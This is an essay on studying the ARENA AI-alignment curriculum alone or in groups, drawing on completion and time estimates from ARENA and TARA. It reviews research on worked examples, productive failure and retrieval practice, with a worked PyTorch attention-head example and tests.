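The programme's short length explains only part of the difference from ML Safety Scholars. If the London participants had left at the ML Safety Scholars rate of 4.9% a week, 21 of the 27 (78%) would have remained after five weeks.

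Participants in London count as finishing if they stay until the end, even if they haven't solved every exercise. The interpretability week was the most popular part of the summer round, but some participants said that they and others had got through only about half of the intended material. A solo learner who plans to complete every notebook is therefore planning to do more than many of the London graduates did.

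### How long they think it would have taken alone

The table gives participants' average estimates, in weeks, of how long they would have needed to reach the same proficiency by themselves.

| Round | Fundamentals | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (April–May 2025) | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
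| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 9.6 |

The total for ARENA 4.0, in 2024, was 10.2 weeks. London participants spend one week on each of the four topics, so by the latest estimate, studying alone would take 2.4 times as long.

The five totals are close together, but they could all be wrong in the same direction, because participants in every round had passed a similar selection process and answered the same kind of question after the same kind of course. The estimates for single topics vary more. Participants in January thought the fundamentals would take 1.6 weeks, and those in May thought 2.6.

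The recent fall in the interpretability estimate may mean that participants in the summer round learned less during the week. On a ten-point scale, they rated their skill at 3.7 before the programme and 6.3 after it, while those in the winter round went from 3.7 to 7.0. Because the estimate is for reaching the same proficiency alone, it can fall when participants learn less in the taught week, even if the exercises are no shorter.

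A group seems to save the least time on evaluations. Participants thought they could have learned that week's material alone in 1.3 weeks, which ARENA takes to mean that they could have picked up much of it independently. They estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Several praised the teaching assistants' command of that subject, though some found the lectures too condensed. A solo learner who can get help with only one topic should probably choose reinforcement learning.

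### The same estimates in part-time weeks

With 40-hour weeks, the estimates from the summer of 2026 break down by topic as follows.

| Topic | Full-time weeks alone | Hours | Weeks at 8 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.6 | 104 | 13 |
| Interpretability | 2.4 | 96 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 132 | 16.5 |
| Evaluations | 1.3 | 52 | 6.5 |
| Total | 9.6 | 384 | 48 |

At this pace, the lowest total from the five rounds, 9.3 weeks, would take about 46 weeks, and the highest, 10.8 weeks, would take 54. The assumed length of a working week affects the estimate more than the choice of round. If participants meant 30 hours of concentration a week, the total would fall from 384 hours to 288, which would take 36 weeks instead of 48.

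The conversion also doesn't account for an hour of study in the evening probably being less productive than an hour in the middle of a full day. Someone who studies in two-hour sessions has to work out where they left off each time, and may be tired from work.

A solo learner can shorten the course by studying only some of the topics. Anyone who already knows neural networks and PyTorch, the software library the exercises use, could skip the fundamentals, leaving 35 weeks. The fundamentals and interpretability alone would take 25 weeks.

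### TARA's Saturdays

TARA taught part of the ARENA curriculum in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. It admitted 21 of 46 applicants based on their written applications, without a coding test or interview, and 19 finished. In its funding application, TARA had aimed for 25 participants and a completion rate of at least 80%.

Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks, from 9:30 to 5:00. Each session began with an hour's lecture. Participants then worked through the exercises in pairs, with a new partner each week and remote help from a teaching assistant. They spent the last three weeks on a project. In the other weeks, they covered about one day of the London programme each Saturday and studied for another 3 hours and 25 minutes on average during the week.

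To finish, TARA participants had to attend at least ten of the 14 sessions and complete a project. They paid a deposit of A$150 at the start, and TARA gave finishers back A$165. Nobody can separate the effect of the deposit from the effect of the Saturday sessions, but research on staking money gives little reason to think the deposit produced most of the result.

TARA's completion rate is the more surprising of the two, because its participants kept their jobs or studies and its selection was much less strict than ARENA's. TARA lost two of its 21 participants over 14 weeks, or about 0.7% a week. At ML Safety Scholars' weekly dropout rate, only about half would have stayed to the end. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for TARA's completion rate is wide, from about 70% to 99%, but even the bottom of that range is well above half.

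ARENA and TARA, which meet in person, lose few participants, while BlueDot Impact and ML Safety Scholars, which worked by video call, lost many. Meeting in person may be part of the explanation. TARA's teaching assistant was remote, so its participants had only one another in the room. But these are only four programmes, and they differ in many other ways. For example, someone who applies to spend 14 Saturdays in a Melbourne office has already thought harder about the commitment than someone who signs up for a weekly call.

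People who finished TARA also covered much less than the whole ARENA curriculum. TARA left out reinforcement learning for lack of time, and its roughly 11 Saturdays of exercises amount to about half of the 20 taught days in London. By TARA's calculation, ARENA's full five weeks would have taken 25 weeks in this format. Even so, seven of the 19 finishers thought 14 weeks was a little too long. A solo learner studying eight hours a week would need more than three times those 14 weeks.

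The hours outside the Saturdays are a rare record of how much such people study without a group. Participants spent almost 11 hours a week on TARA, including lunch, but only 3 hours and 25 minutes of that was in their own time. At that rate, 384 hours would take 112 weeks. This overestimates how long studying alone would take, since anyone doing so would also have their Saturdays free, and people who have just spent a full day on the exercises have less reason to return to them during the week. But TARA's organisers suggest adding shared working sessions during the week to help people engage with the material outside the Saturdays.

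### The chance of finishing alone

TARA asked its 19 finishers how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum on their own. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine of them put their chances at 30% or lower. The other ten must therefore have averaged at least 52%, so the overall average may not describe an individual learner's chances well.

If the average is right, about eight of the 19 would have finished without TARA, so the programme more than doubled their chances of finishing. That is a larger effect on completion than any trial of planning prompts, deadlines or software tools found.

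Both this estimate and the 9.6 weeks are guesses by selected participants who stayed to the end. They could be wrong in several ways, and not all in the same direction. The table compares each estimate with the true figure for a typical person who starts ARENA at home.

| Possible source of error | Effect on the 9.6 weeks | Effect on the 41.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Participants were abler or more committed than most solo learners | Too low | Too high |
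| Those who left the programmes did not answer | Slightly too low | Slightly too high |
| People underestimate how long tasks take and overestimate their persistence | Too low | Too high |
| Material looks easier once someone has explained it | Too low | Too high |
| Participants wanted to give credit to a programme they had enjoyed | Too high | Too low |
| People who struggle alone are more likely to join a group | Little effect | Too low |

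The missing dropouts matter least. If both people who left TARA had put their chances at zero, the average would fall only from 41.8% to 37.8%. For London, one missing answer out of 27 could hardly change the estimate of study time.

Overconfidence is probably a bigger problem, as suggested by the 15% completion rate among people who intended to finish a Harvard or MIT course. TARA's participants were better informed when they answered, because they had spent 14 weeks on these exercises and knew how difficult they were. They had also just shown that they could keep going, though with a group's help.

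Gratitude may have biased the answers in the other direction. Participants in the summer round in London rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10, and TARA's gave an average of 9.43 when asked whether they would recommend it. People who have enjoyed a free course may well exaggerate how badly they would have done without it. TARA also stood to benefit from a low answer, since it published the figure in a report that asked for funding for another round. A neutral researcher might have asked the question differently, or asked it before the course as well as after, though this doesn't mean that anyone adjusted the figure.

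The wording is also ambiguous. TARA covered about half of ARENA, and participants may have been thinking of that half or of the whole curriculum, including the reinforcement learning they had not seen. TARA apparently gave them no time limit either, so a person might reasonably believe they would finish eventually, but not within a year.

At TARA's pace of almost 11 hours a week, 384 hours take about 35 weeks. The estimate that 41.8% of people would remain after that time implies that about 2.4% would leave each week, half the rate at ML Safety Scholars, whose students had far more support.

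The 41.8% figure is therefore probably too high for a typical person who opens the notebooks at home, though it may be about right for someone who resembles TARA's participants and works well alone. Most of the likely errors in the 9.6-week figure would make it too low, so an ordinary solo learner will probably need more than 384 hours to reach the level of the London participants.

### Structure and speed

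A group could help people finish by teaching them faster, so that they have fewer weeks in which to give up, or by making them less likely to give up in any given week. One participant in ARENA's summer round thought speed was less important. The main benefit for them was that the programme "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

Another doubted that they would have learned "even 10% of any of this" by working through the curriculum alone. This is hard to reconcile with the average estimate of study time unless the person expected to stop, because someone who learns 2.4 times more slowly would still learn all of it eventually. In the winter round, a participant told ARENA that they had worked harder at the exercises because they were there in person.

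TARA's figures allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Suppose people studying alone dropped out at the same low weekly rate as TARA's participants, but needed 35 weeks because they learned more slowly. About 78% would finish, compared with 90% at TARA. The participants estimated 41.8%. Slower learning therefore accounts for about 12 percentage points of the difference, and the remaining 36 would have to come from a higher weekly dropout rate. This calculation takes both sets of guesses at face value and ignores that TARA covered only half the material. Still, many of TARA's finishers seem to have agreed with the participant who credited structure over speed.

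By contrast, another participant in the summer round said that one day of building the language model GPT-2 from scratch felt like months of learning. The average estimate for the whole week's material was 2.6 weeks, so either the day was exceptional or the participant exaggerated, but some people clearly value the speed.

A fixed timetable also has drawbacks. Around ten of the 26 London participants criticised the morning lectures, most often because the lectures felt rushed. Six thought the programme was too short, and those who wanted more time mostly wanted it to review the material, organise what they had learned and catch up if they fell behind. A solo learner can do all of this at any time. Participants disagreed about pair programming more than about any other part of the programme. Many thought it was the most valuable way to do the exercises, but some at TARA felt held back by a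 partner with a different skill level.

People studying alone can copy much of TARA's format without a programme. They need two or more learners in the same city, a free room, a regular day and about one day's worth of ARENA exercises per meeting. Expert help is harder to find, but they could share the cost. TARA offered its teachers A$80 an hour in 2026, and at that rate five learners could buy an hour of help a week for A$16 each. It is unknown whether this would keep people going as well as TARA did. An informal group has no organiser and no deposit, and it may stop meeting when one or two people leave.

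### TARA in 2026

TARA expanded in 2026. It announced that its first round that year would run from 7 March to 13 June and add reinforcement learning to the topics. The announcement described the programme as free and did not mention a deposit. Each teaching assistant was to look after about 26 people in two cities. Before the round started, TARA's founder, Yanni Kyriacos, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the programme had accepted about 75 people across six cities in the Asia-Pacific region and that nine places were still open.

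TARA does not appear to have published a completion rate for that round. With 75 people, the rate's margin of error would be about half as wide as in 2025. If TARA has dropped the deposit, comparing the two rates would also give a first hint of whether the deposit affected completion, although the cities, participants and topics changed as well.

*Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, a series of short posts by TARA's technical programme manager, invited applications for a second 2026 round by 26 July and listed other "results so far" for the programme. These were a 90% likelihood of recommending it, 95% of people very or extremely satisfied with how TARA ran it, and 91% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. Broeren doesn't say which rounds the figures cover, but the 95% presumably includes people from the first round of 2026, because every finisher in 2025 was very or extremely satisfied with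 the management.

Broeren also reports that 60% of the 2025 graduates TARA surveyed (nine of 15) had won a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. If none of the other six people who started had found one, the proportion would be nine of 21, or 43%. Neither figure shows how much TARA contributed, because people who give up 14 Saturdays to study alignment are likely to apply for such positions anyway.

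### How to count solo finishers

ARENA is best placed to replace these guesses with a count. In its report on the autumn 2025 round, it acknowledged putting most of its effort into the London programme and simply making the material available to everyone else. It planned to write content for a wider audience and to improve its website so that people studying alone would stay engaged. By early 2026, ARENA had moved all the exercises to a new site and intended to add user accounts and progress trackers over time.

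With user accounts, ARENA could measure a completion rate by counting how many people start each chapter and how many reach the end. It would need to exclude people doing the exercises in a group such as TARA. A site without accounts can record visits, but it can't show whether the same person opened the first reinforcement learning exercise in March and the last in June. Even with accounts, ARENA would miss anyone who downloads the notebooks and works offline.

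Applications are another possible source. TARA requires its teachers to have completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum, so applicants for those roles presumably describe how they did so, and some will have studied alone. ARENA could also ask everyone who applies which exercises they have already finished. The answers would show that some people finish alone and roughly how many of them want to go further, but not the completion rate, because people who gave up are less likely to apply.

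The more than 500 people whom ARENA turned down in 2026 would be more useful to study. They wanted to learn this material, they could get it free, and ARENA has a record of their applications. If ARENA asked them a year later how far they had got, it would have a completion rate for motivated people without a place. The best comparison would be between applicants who narrowly missed selection and those who narrowly got in, since the two groups should be similar in ability and commitment.

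ARENA could also contact the people it selected who couldn't attend, eight of them in the summer round alone. They had passed all the same tests as the London participants. There are few of them, and whatever kept them from coming to London may also have kept them from studying at home, but any who tried to learn the material without a group could describe what happened.

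## Worked examples and when to stop using them

A solo learner who gets stuck on an ARENA exercise has to decide when to open the written solution, which is one click away. The decision affects how much they learn. It also affects how many weeks the curriculum takes, and so how likely they are to finish.

A worked example is a problem presented with a full, step-by-step written solution for study. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000), a review of the research, includes one about a box that holds three red balls and two white ones. The problem is to find the probability of drawing a red ball first and a white ball second, without putting the first ball back.

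1. Three of the five balls are red, so the probability of red on the first draw is 3/5.
2. Two of the four remaining balls are white, so the probability of white on the second draw is 2/4.
3. The probability of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.

Beginners often learn more from studying a worked example, which shows each step of a solution, than from solving the problem themselves. This advantage shrinks as they learn, and eventually they can learn more from solving problems.

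### The algebra experiments

Sweller and Cooper (1985) ran five experiments on learning algebra. The first compared mathematics students in Year 9, in Year 11 and at university. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. Sweller and Cooper took this as evidence that skill in algebra depends on knowing many schemas, each consisting of a problem type and the moves that solve it.

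The other four experiments tested whether worked examples help people acquire schemas. A typical problem was to solve a = af + c for a. Subtracting af from both sides, factoring out a, and dividing by 1 − f gives a = c / (1 − f).

All the students first saw a few worked examples. One group then received pairs of problems, with the first already worked and a similar one to solve. The other group had to solve both problems in each pair. Both groups therefore practised solving problems, but the first group solved half as many. Both then took a test without examples.

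Students needed much less time to study a worked example than to solve the equivalent problem, and those who had studied examples did better on similar problems afterwards. According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, in an experiment that held study time constant, the example group took about half as long on similar test problems and made about a fifth as many errors.

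The example group did no better on test problems with a different structure. Sweller and Cooper concluded that students may need a lot of practice on a wider range of problems before they learn general rules. Two years later, they gave students more time to learn, and the example group also did better on unfamiliar problems. Someone who studies the solution to one ARENA exercise can therefore expect to manage a close variant of it, but not yet a new kind of problem.

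### The working-memory explanation

In *Story of a Research Program*, Sweller (2016) traces the idea to an earlier experiment with a number puzzle. Students had to turn one number into another, and could only multiply by 3 or subtract 29. To get from 15 to 19, for example, they would go through 45, 16 and 48. The solution was always to alternate the two moves. Nearly all the students solved the puzzles, but very few noticed this rule.

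Sweller attributes this to means-ends analysis, the usual way people approach an unfamiliar problem. For the equation a = af + c, it goes roughly like this:

1. Compare the equation with the goal, which is to have a alone on one side.
2. Find a difference between them. Here, a appears on both sides.
3. Think of an operation that might remove the difference, such as dividing by a or subtracting af.
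4. Work out the result and check whether it is closer to the goal. If it isn't, go back and try another operation.

The student has to keep the equation, the goal, the difference between them, the operation and its result in mind at once. Working memory, which stores what a person is currently thinking about, holds only a few items, and only briefly. The search can fill it completely, so the student may reach the answer without storing anything in long-term memory about why the moves worked or which other problems they would solve.

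A student who reads the solution has to think about only two neighbouring lines at a time and the operation that connects them. This leaves some working memory free to notice the pattern: collect the terms that contain *a*, then factor out *a*.

Contrary to the theory, Sweller's group found no advantage for worked examples in geometry and physics problems. Atkinson and colleagues describe a geometry experiment by Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) in which students who had studied examples were even slower on the test. Sweller's explanation is that conventional geometry examples separate the text from the diagram, so finding "angle ABC" in the diagram takes up the working memory that the example was supposed to free.

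Tarmizi and Sweller devised this explanation after their experiment failed, so by itself it was weak evidence for the theory, but they could test it. When they wrote the explanatory text onto the diagram, worked examples again beat problem solving. Ward and Sweller (1990) found the same with physics homework in ordinary high-school classes.

Machine-learning code probably poses the same difficulty as geometry, because a learner may have to match a formula in a paper to a diagram of a transformer and then to a function in a notebook. Writing each array's dimensions in a comment beside the line that creates it should reduce the searching, though nobody seems to have tested this with alignment exercises.

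### How large the effect is

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies of students from primary school to university. The average effect size was 0.48, which puts the average student who studied worked examples ahead of about 68% of those who did not. Examples helped students learn new material and practise it, and correct solutions alone worked better than sets that included wrong ones.

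The effect was smaller in studies that also prompted students to explain the examples to themselves. This is surprising, because Atkinson and colleagues had recommended encouraging such explanations. The result suggests that learners shouldn't spend half an hour annotating every solution, but it doesn't show that explaining does harm, because the studies with prompts may have differed from the others in other ways.

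*The worked-example effect* reports two experiments that address critics who think worked examples look effective only because the comparison groups had to solve problems without help. Both experiments used the Cognitive Tutor, a program that guides students as they solve problems, and added examples whose steps gradually disappeared. In the first experiment, students who had the examples reached about the same level of skill and understanding as the others in less time. The second experiment also found a time saving. Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2012) found that examples saved time with this program too, but students who solved every problem made fewer errors and asked for fewer hints on the practice problems.

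These comparisons are probably the closest to solo study today, because a learner can get help from a chatbot. They suggest that worked examples mainly save time for learners who have good help. Even a small saving would matter in a long curriculum. If studying more solutions cut ARENA's 384 hours by a tenth, someone studying eight hours a week would finish almost five weeks sooner. At the weekly dropout rate of ML Safety Scholars, 11% of learners would finish instead of 9%.

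### Labels in programming examples

Researchers in programming education have tested examples with subgoal labels, which are short notes on what a group of lines of code is for. In a loop, the labels might be "set the starting values", "decide when to stop" and "update the total". Morrison, Margulieux and Guzdial argue in *Subgoals, Context, and Worked Examples in Learning Computing Problem Solving* that ordinary programming materials may overload students and that labels reduce the load.

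*The curious case of loops* (Morrison, Margulieux and Decker, 2020) combined three experiments on worked examples. Two groups did best, both with "medium-large effect sizes". One was given labels and practised on problems that differed more from the examples. The other wrote its own labels and practised on problems closer to the examples. Perhaps students can cope with inventing labels or with unfamiliar problems, but not with both at once.

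Most early experiments with subgoal labels in programming were laboratory sessions of about an hour. Margulieux, Morrison and Decker then tested the labels in introductory programming courses. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Reducing Withdrawal and Failure Rates with Labeled Subgoals* (2023), students given labelled examples did better on quizzes taken within a week of first seeing new material, but not on the final exams overall. They were also less likely to withdraw or fail.

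This is one of the few results on worked examples that concern finishing a course. It may also help explain the exam result. If the labels kept some struggling students from dropping out, those students would have lowered the group's average exam score and hidden part of any gain.

Labels take little effort to add. Atkinson and colleagues describe experiments by Richard Catrambone in which having a label mattered more than its exact wording, and just separating the groups of steps on the page worked as well. A solo learner can do the same with blank lines and short comments.

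### Expertise reversal and fading

Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller (2003) reviewed evidence that guidance which helps beginners can help advanced learners less, or even hinder them, an effect called expertise reversal. According to *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of their article, learners who already have a schema for a problem don't need the explanation but still have to process it and compare it with what they know, which uses up working memory. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) notes that the findings fit well with research since the 1960s on how different teaching methods suit different students.

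The newest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, covers 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 people. It supports the idea that beginners and advanced learners need different amounts of help. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, which discusses the meta-analysis, adds that motivation may explain the difference, because support makes beginners feel more competent while experts may feel that it takes away their freedom. If so, too much guidance could make advanced learners quit as well as slow them down.

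Whether a learner counts as an expert depends on the topic. A software engineer who has never studied language models may need a complete worked example of attention, but would waste time on an explanation of how Python functions work. The same person could need full guidance in one ARENA exercise set and almost none in the next.

Fading reduces guidance by removing steps from the example one at a time. With the coloured balls, the student would first study all three steps. The next problem would have different numbers and leave out the final multiplication. Another would leave out the last two steps, and the one after that would give only the question. The examples that saved time in the Cognitive Tutor were faded in this way.

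Students learned least when they saw a set of examples and met the matching problems only later, according to a 2011 book by Sweller, Kalyuga and Ayres quoted in Research School Network's *Using example-problem pairs in mathematics teaching*. They learned more when an example was followed immediately by a similar problem. Reading all the solutions in an ARENA chapter before trying any of its exercises is therefore a poor plan.

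Atkinson and colleagues say that worked examples are most useful while a learner is still solving problems by analogy or beginning to form general rules. Learners eventually have to stop relying on examples, because becoming fast and fluent takes practice at solving problems.

### Trying the problem before the lesson

The psychologist Manu Kapur argues for the opposite order, known as productive failure. Students first try to solve a problem that needs a concept, and the teacher then explains the concept, building on their attempts. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, use the standard deviation as an example. In a conventional lesson, the teacher would explain the formula before students apply it.

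For example, a student might try to measure how spread out the numbers 2, 4 and 9 are by adding up their differences from the average, 5. The differences are −3, −1 and 4, which add up to zero, as they do for any set of numbers. A student who has run into this problem has a reason to care when the teacher says the formula squares the differences.

Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a moderate advantage for trying a problem before being taught how to solve it. But Sinha told Tech & Learning, in *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education*, that teaching first works equally well if the goal is to carry out a procedure, such as calculating a standard deviation. Trying the problem first helps more with understanding why the steps work and using the idea in a new context. Second- and fifth-grade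 pupils did not get the same advantage from it as older students.

One piece of evidence for productive failure is much weaker than it looks, because students chose whether to take part. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser*, a 2021 release from ETH Zurich, describes a university course that offered optional exercises to attempt before the lectures. About 60% of students did them. About 55% of students normally pass the course, but the success rate among those who did the exercises was "20 percent higher".

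If that means 20 percentage points, 75% of them passed. But if the exercises had no effect and 55% of the whole class passed as usual, 25% of the students who skipped the exercises would have passed, which is believable for people who don't do optional work. Selection alone could therefore produce the whole difference. The randomised comparisons in productive failure research don't have this problem.

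Sweller's and Kapur's results are easier to reconcile than their advice because their experiments compare different things. In Sweller's algebra experiments, every student saw some worked examples at the start, and the groups differed in how they practised afterwards. In Kapur's productive failure experiments, both groups received an explanation, but only one group tried a problem first. An early attempt could prepare students for an explanation even if a long series of unaided problems is an inefficient way to practise.

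The two lines of research also measure different outcomes. The 1985 experiments found gains in speed and accuracy on familiar problems, while the evidence for productive failure mainly concerns understanding and transfer (using knowledge on problems unlike those practised). Productive failure also requires a problem that students know enough to attempt in several ways, so a learner who has never seen matrix multiplication can't make an informative mistake about the attention mechanism.

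Students may not even need to make the mistakes themselves. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), some students watched another student's whole failed attempt before the lesson. The more these observers already knew, the more they learned from the lesson, but prior knowledge made no difference among students who made their own attempts.

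There is less evidence for programming. The blog post *productive failure* discusses a 2025 paper by Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara on using the method to teach introductory Python. The paper describes such work in computing education as in its infancy.

### An attention head in three versions

An attention head is the part of a language model that moves information between words. In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", a head might bring information about the cat to the position of "it". A learner could spend ten minutes trying to invent a way to do this before seeing any code.

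Most of the code in an attention head calculates how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. If the model gave each word a plain average of all the words before it, "because" would count as much as "cat".

The complete PyTorch version has a label for each subgoal. The input `x` has one row of numbers per word, the four `W` matrices hold what the head learned in training, and `@` multiplies matrices.

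```python
import torch

def attention_head(x, W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O):
    # Make a query, a key and a value for each word
    q = x @ W_Q
    k = x @ W_K
    v = x @ W_V

    # Score each word's query against every word's key
    scores = q @ k.T / k.shape[-1] ** 0.5

    # Rule out words that come later in the text
    later = torch.triu(torch.ones_like(scores), diagonal=1).bool()
    scores = scores.masked_fill(later, float("-inf"))

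    # Turn each row of scores into weights that add up to 1
    weights = scores.softmax(dim=-1)

    # Mix the values using the weights
    return weights @ v @ W_O
```

Suppose the third word has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first, second and third words. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Most of the head's output at the third position therefore comes from the first word.

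Two or three questions are enough at this stage, preferably ones the learner can check by running the code:

- For a six-word sentence, what shape is `weights`, and how many numbers in its first row are not zero?
- Why does the code give later words a score of minus infinity instead of zero?

For the first question, `weights` is six by six, and its first row has one non-zero number because the first word can draw only on itself. For the second, suppose the second word has scores of 1 and 1 for the first two words. If the third word's score were zero, the third word would still get a weight of about 16%, because *e* to the power of zero is 1. A model in training could then draw on the words it is supposed to predict.

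The faded version omits two lines of the function, the one that calculates `scores` from the queries and keys and the one that calculates `weights`. The labels stay, so the learner knows what each missing line has to do. A learner who can fill both gaps could remove the two masking lines next, and then the labels.

The last version is a blank function with tests:

```python
def attention_head(x, W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O):
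    raise NotImplementedError()

x = torch.randn(6, 16)
W_Q, W_K, W_V = (torch.randn(16, 4) for _ in range(3))
W_O = torch.randn(4, 16)
out = attention_head(x, W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O)

# Shape: one row of output for each word
assert out.shape == x.shape

# Last word: changing it must not affect earlier words
x2 = x.clone()
x2[-1] = torch.randn(16)
out2 = attention_head(x2, W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O)
assert torch.allclose(out[:-1], out2[:-1], atol=1e-4)

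# First word: it can draw only on itself
assert torch.allclose(out[0], x[0] @ W_V @ W_O, atol=1e-4)
```

A function that does no attention at all can pass every one of these tests. If the learner writes only `return x @ W_V @ W_O`, the output for each word depends on that word alone. Keeping the complete version under another name and checking that both functions give the same output would catch this. The table shows which mistakes each test would reveal.

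| Mistake | Shape | Last word | First word | Same output as complete version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking of later words | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Softmax down the columns instead of along the rows | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| No division by the square root | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Each word ignores the others | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Even the last test can't show whether the learner knows why the masking is there.

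### When to open an ARENA solution

ARENA's notebooks mostly start at the blank-function stage. A typical exercise explains the idea, then gives the function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should return. The learner writes the body and runs ARENA's test. Many exercises include a suggested maximum time, and the solution is in a collapsed section underneath.

The notebooks don't usually include half-finished solutions, but a solo learner can make one by copying the full solution and deleting a few lines. A chatbot can do this in seconds, with the advantage that the learner doesn't see the deleted lines first.

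Learners who open the solution too early miss the attempt that might have prepared them to understand it, and they don't find out which part they couldn't do. Those who already know the technique gain little from reading it again, as one would expect from research on expertise reversal. The most common danger is probably that a clear solution is easy to follow, so readers think they could have written it. A simple way to check is to close the solution and write the function from scratch, which is also a form of self-testing.

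A real beginner who looks at the solution early can still learn from the exercise. It becomes a worked example, which is a good way to learn as long as a similar problem comes straight afterwards. The learner can create one by changing the exercise slightly, for instance by reading the code for one attention head and then writing a version that handles several at once.

Waiting too long has the drawback that Sweller saw in the number puzzles. A learner can keep changing dimensions and transposing matrices until the test passes without understanding why the code works. Staying stuck for an extra 20 minutes on each of 100 exercises also adds 33 hours, or about four weeks at eight hours a week.

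No experiment seems to have tested how long an alignment learner should wait before opening the solution. ARENA's suggested time is a reasonable upper limit, but the kind of difficulty probably matters more than the number of minutes. A learner who knows that the next line must turn scores into weights, but has forgotten the name of the PyTorch function, only needs to look it up. A learner who has an idea that might work should try it, even if it fails. But a learner who can't say what the next line is for is missing the schema and is unlikely to find it by searching longer. They should open the solution, study that part, and close it before writing the rest.

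## Testing yourself, spacing and practice questions

Closing an ARENA solution and writing the function from scratch is a form of retrieval practice, which means learning material by recalling it from memory. Rereading is easier and makes a text feel familiar. In the first few minutes afterwards, people who reread remember more than people who tested themselves, but two days later they remember less.

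### Rereading compared with recall

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 120 students two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. After reading both, each student spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other. Nobody told them what they had missed. The researchers scored a final test by counting how many of the 30 ideas in each passage the students could recall. A third of the students took this test after five minutes, a third after two days and a third after a week.

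| Time until the final test | Passage they reread | Passage they recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

When students first tried to recall a passage, they remembered about 70% of it, so they reviewed only that part, whereas rereading covered all of it. They still remembered slightly more of the recalled passage after a week than other students remembered of the reread passage after two days.

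In a second experiment, 180 students spent four sessions on one passage. One group read it in all four sessions. A second group read it in the first three and took a recall test in the fourth, and a third group read it in one session and took recall tests in the other three. Before leaving, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to remember the passage in a week.

| Sessions | Average number of readings | Expected memory | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
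|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The group that reread was the most confident but remembered the least after a week. Solo learners who judge a study method by how well they know a paper when they finish studying it will therefore tend to choose rereading.

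The second experiment is a less even comparison than the first, because a reading session lasted five minutes and a recall test lasted ten. The three groups spent 20, 25 and 35 minutes on the passage, so the extra time may explain some of the last group's advantage. Its lead over the middle group, 61% against 56%, is also small enough to be chance. One recall test raised the share of the passage students remembered a week later by 16 percentage points, and two more may have added nothing. Someone with little time could reasonably test their recall of each paper once on the day they read it and leave further tests for another day.

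### Recall compared with drawing diagrams

Rereading is a weak baseline, so Karpicke and a colleague at Purdue University later compared recall with concept mapping, in which students draw a diagram of how the ideas in a text connect. Teachers often recommend concept mapping as an active way to study.

Eighty undergraduates read a science text. Some then drew a concept map with the text in front of them. Others wrote down what they could remember, reread the text and recalled it again. Both groups worked for the same total time. On a short-answer test a week later, the recall group scored 67% and the mapping group 45%, an effect size of 1.5. Mapping was not significantly better than rereading. The recall group also did better on questions that required connecting several ideas, so recall helped with more than remembering individual sentences.

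In the next experiment, 120 students studied one text by recalling it and another by concept mapping, and 101 of them did better on the text they had recalled. Recall worked better even when the final test was to draw a concept map from memory. Yet 90 of the 120 had predicted that mapping would work at least as well.

This suggests a small change to how people take notes on alignment papers. Drawing a diagram of how the parts of a transformer fit together while looking at the paper takes effort but little recall. Drawing it from memory, then correcting it against the paper, takes about the same time and provides retrieval practice.

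### Average effects

Rowland's 2014 meta-analysis, *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, found an average effect size of 0.50 across many experiments that compared testing with restudying. Schwieren and colleagues found a similar average, 0.56, in a 2017 meta-analysis. Another 2017 meta-analysis found that practice tests were better than restudying and every other activity researchers had compared them with.

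These averages are well below the effects in Karpicke's experiments, so 0.5 is the better forecast. The similar average for worked examples, 0.48, doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because researchers compared self-testing with rereading and worked examples mostly with solving problems.

*Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) combined 222 studies of 48,478 students and concluded that quizzes help in real classes, as they do in laboratories.

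Rowland found that testing helped more when the first test required people to recall the answer than when they only had to recognise it, as in a multiple-choice quiz. He took this as evidence that the effort of remembering contributes to the benefit. A learner who asks a chatbot for practice questions should therefore ask for open-ended ones.

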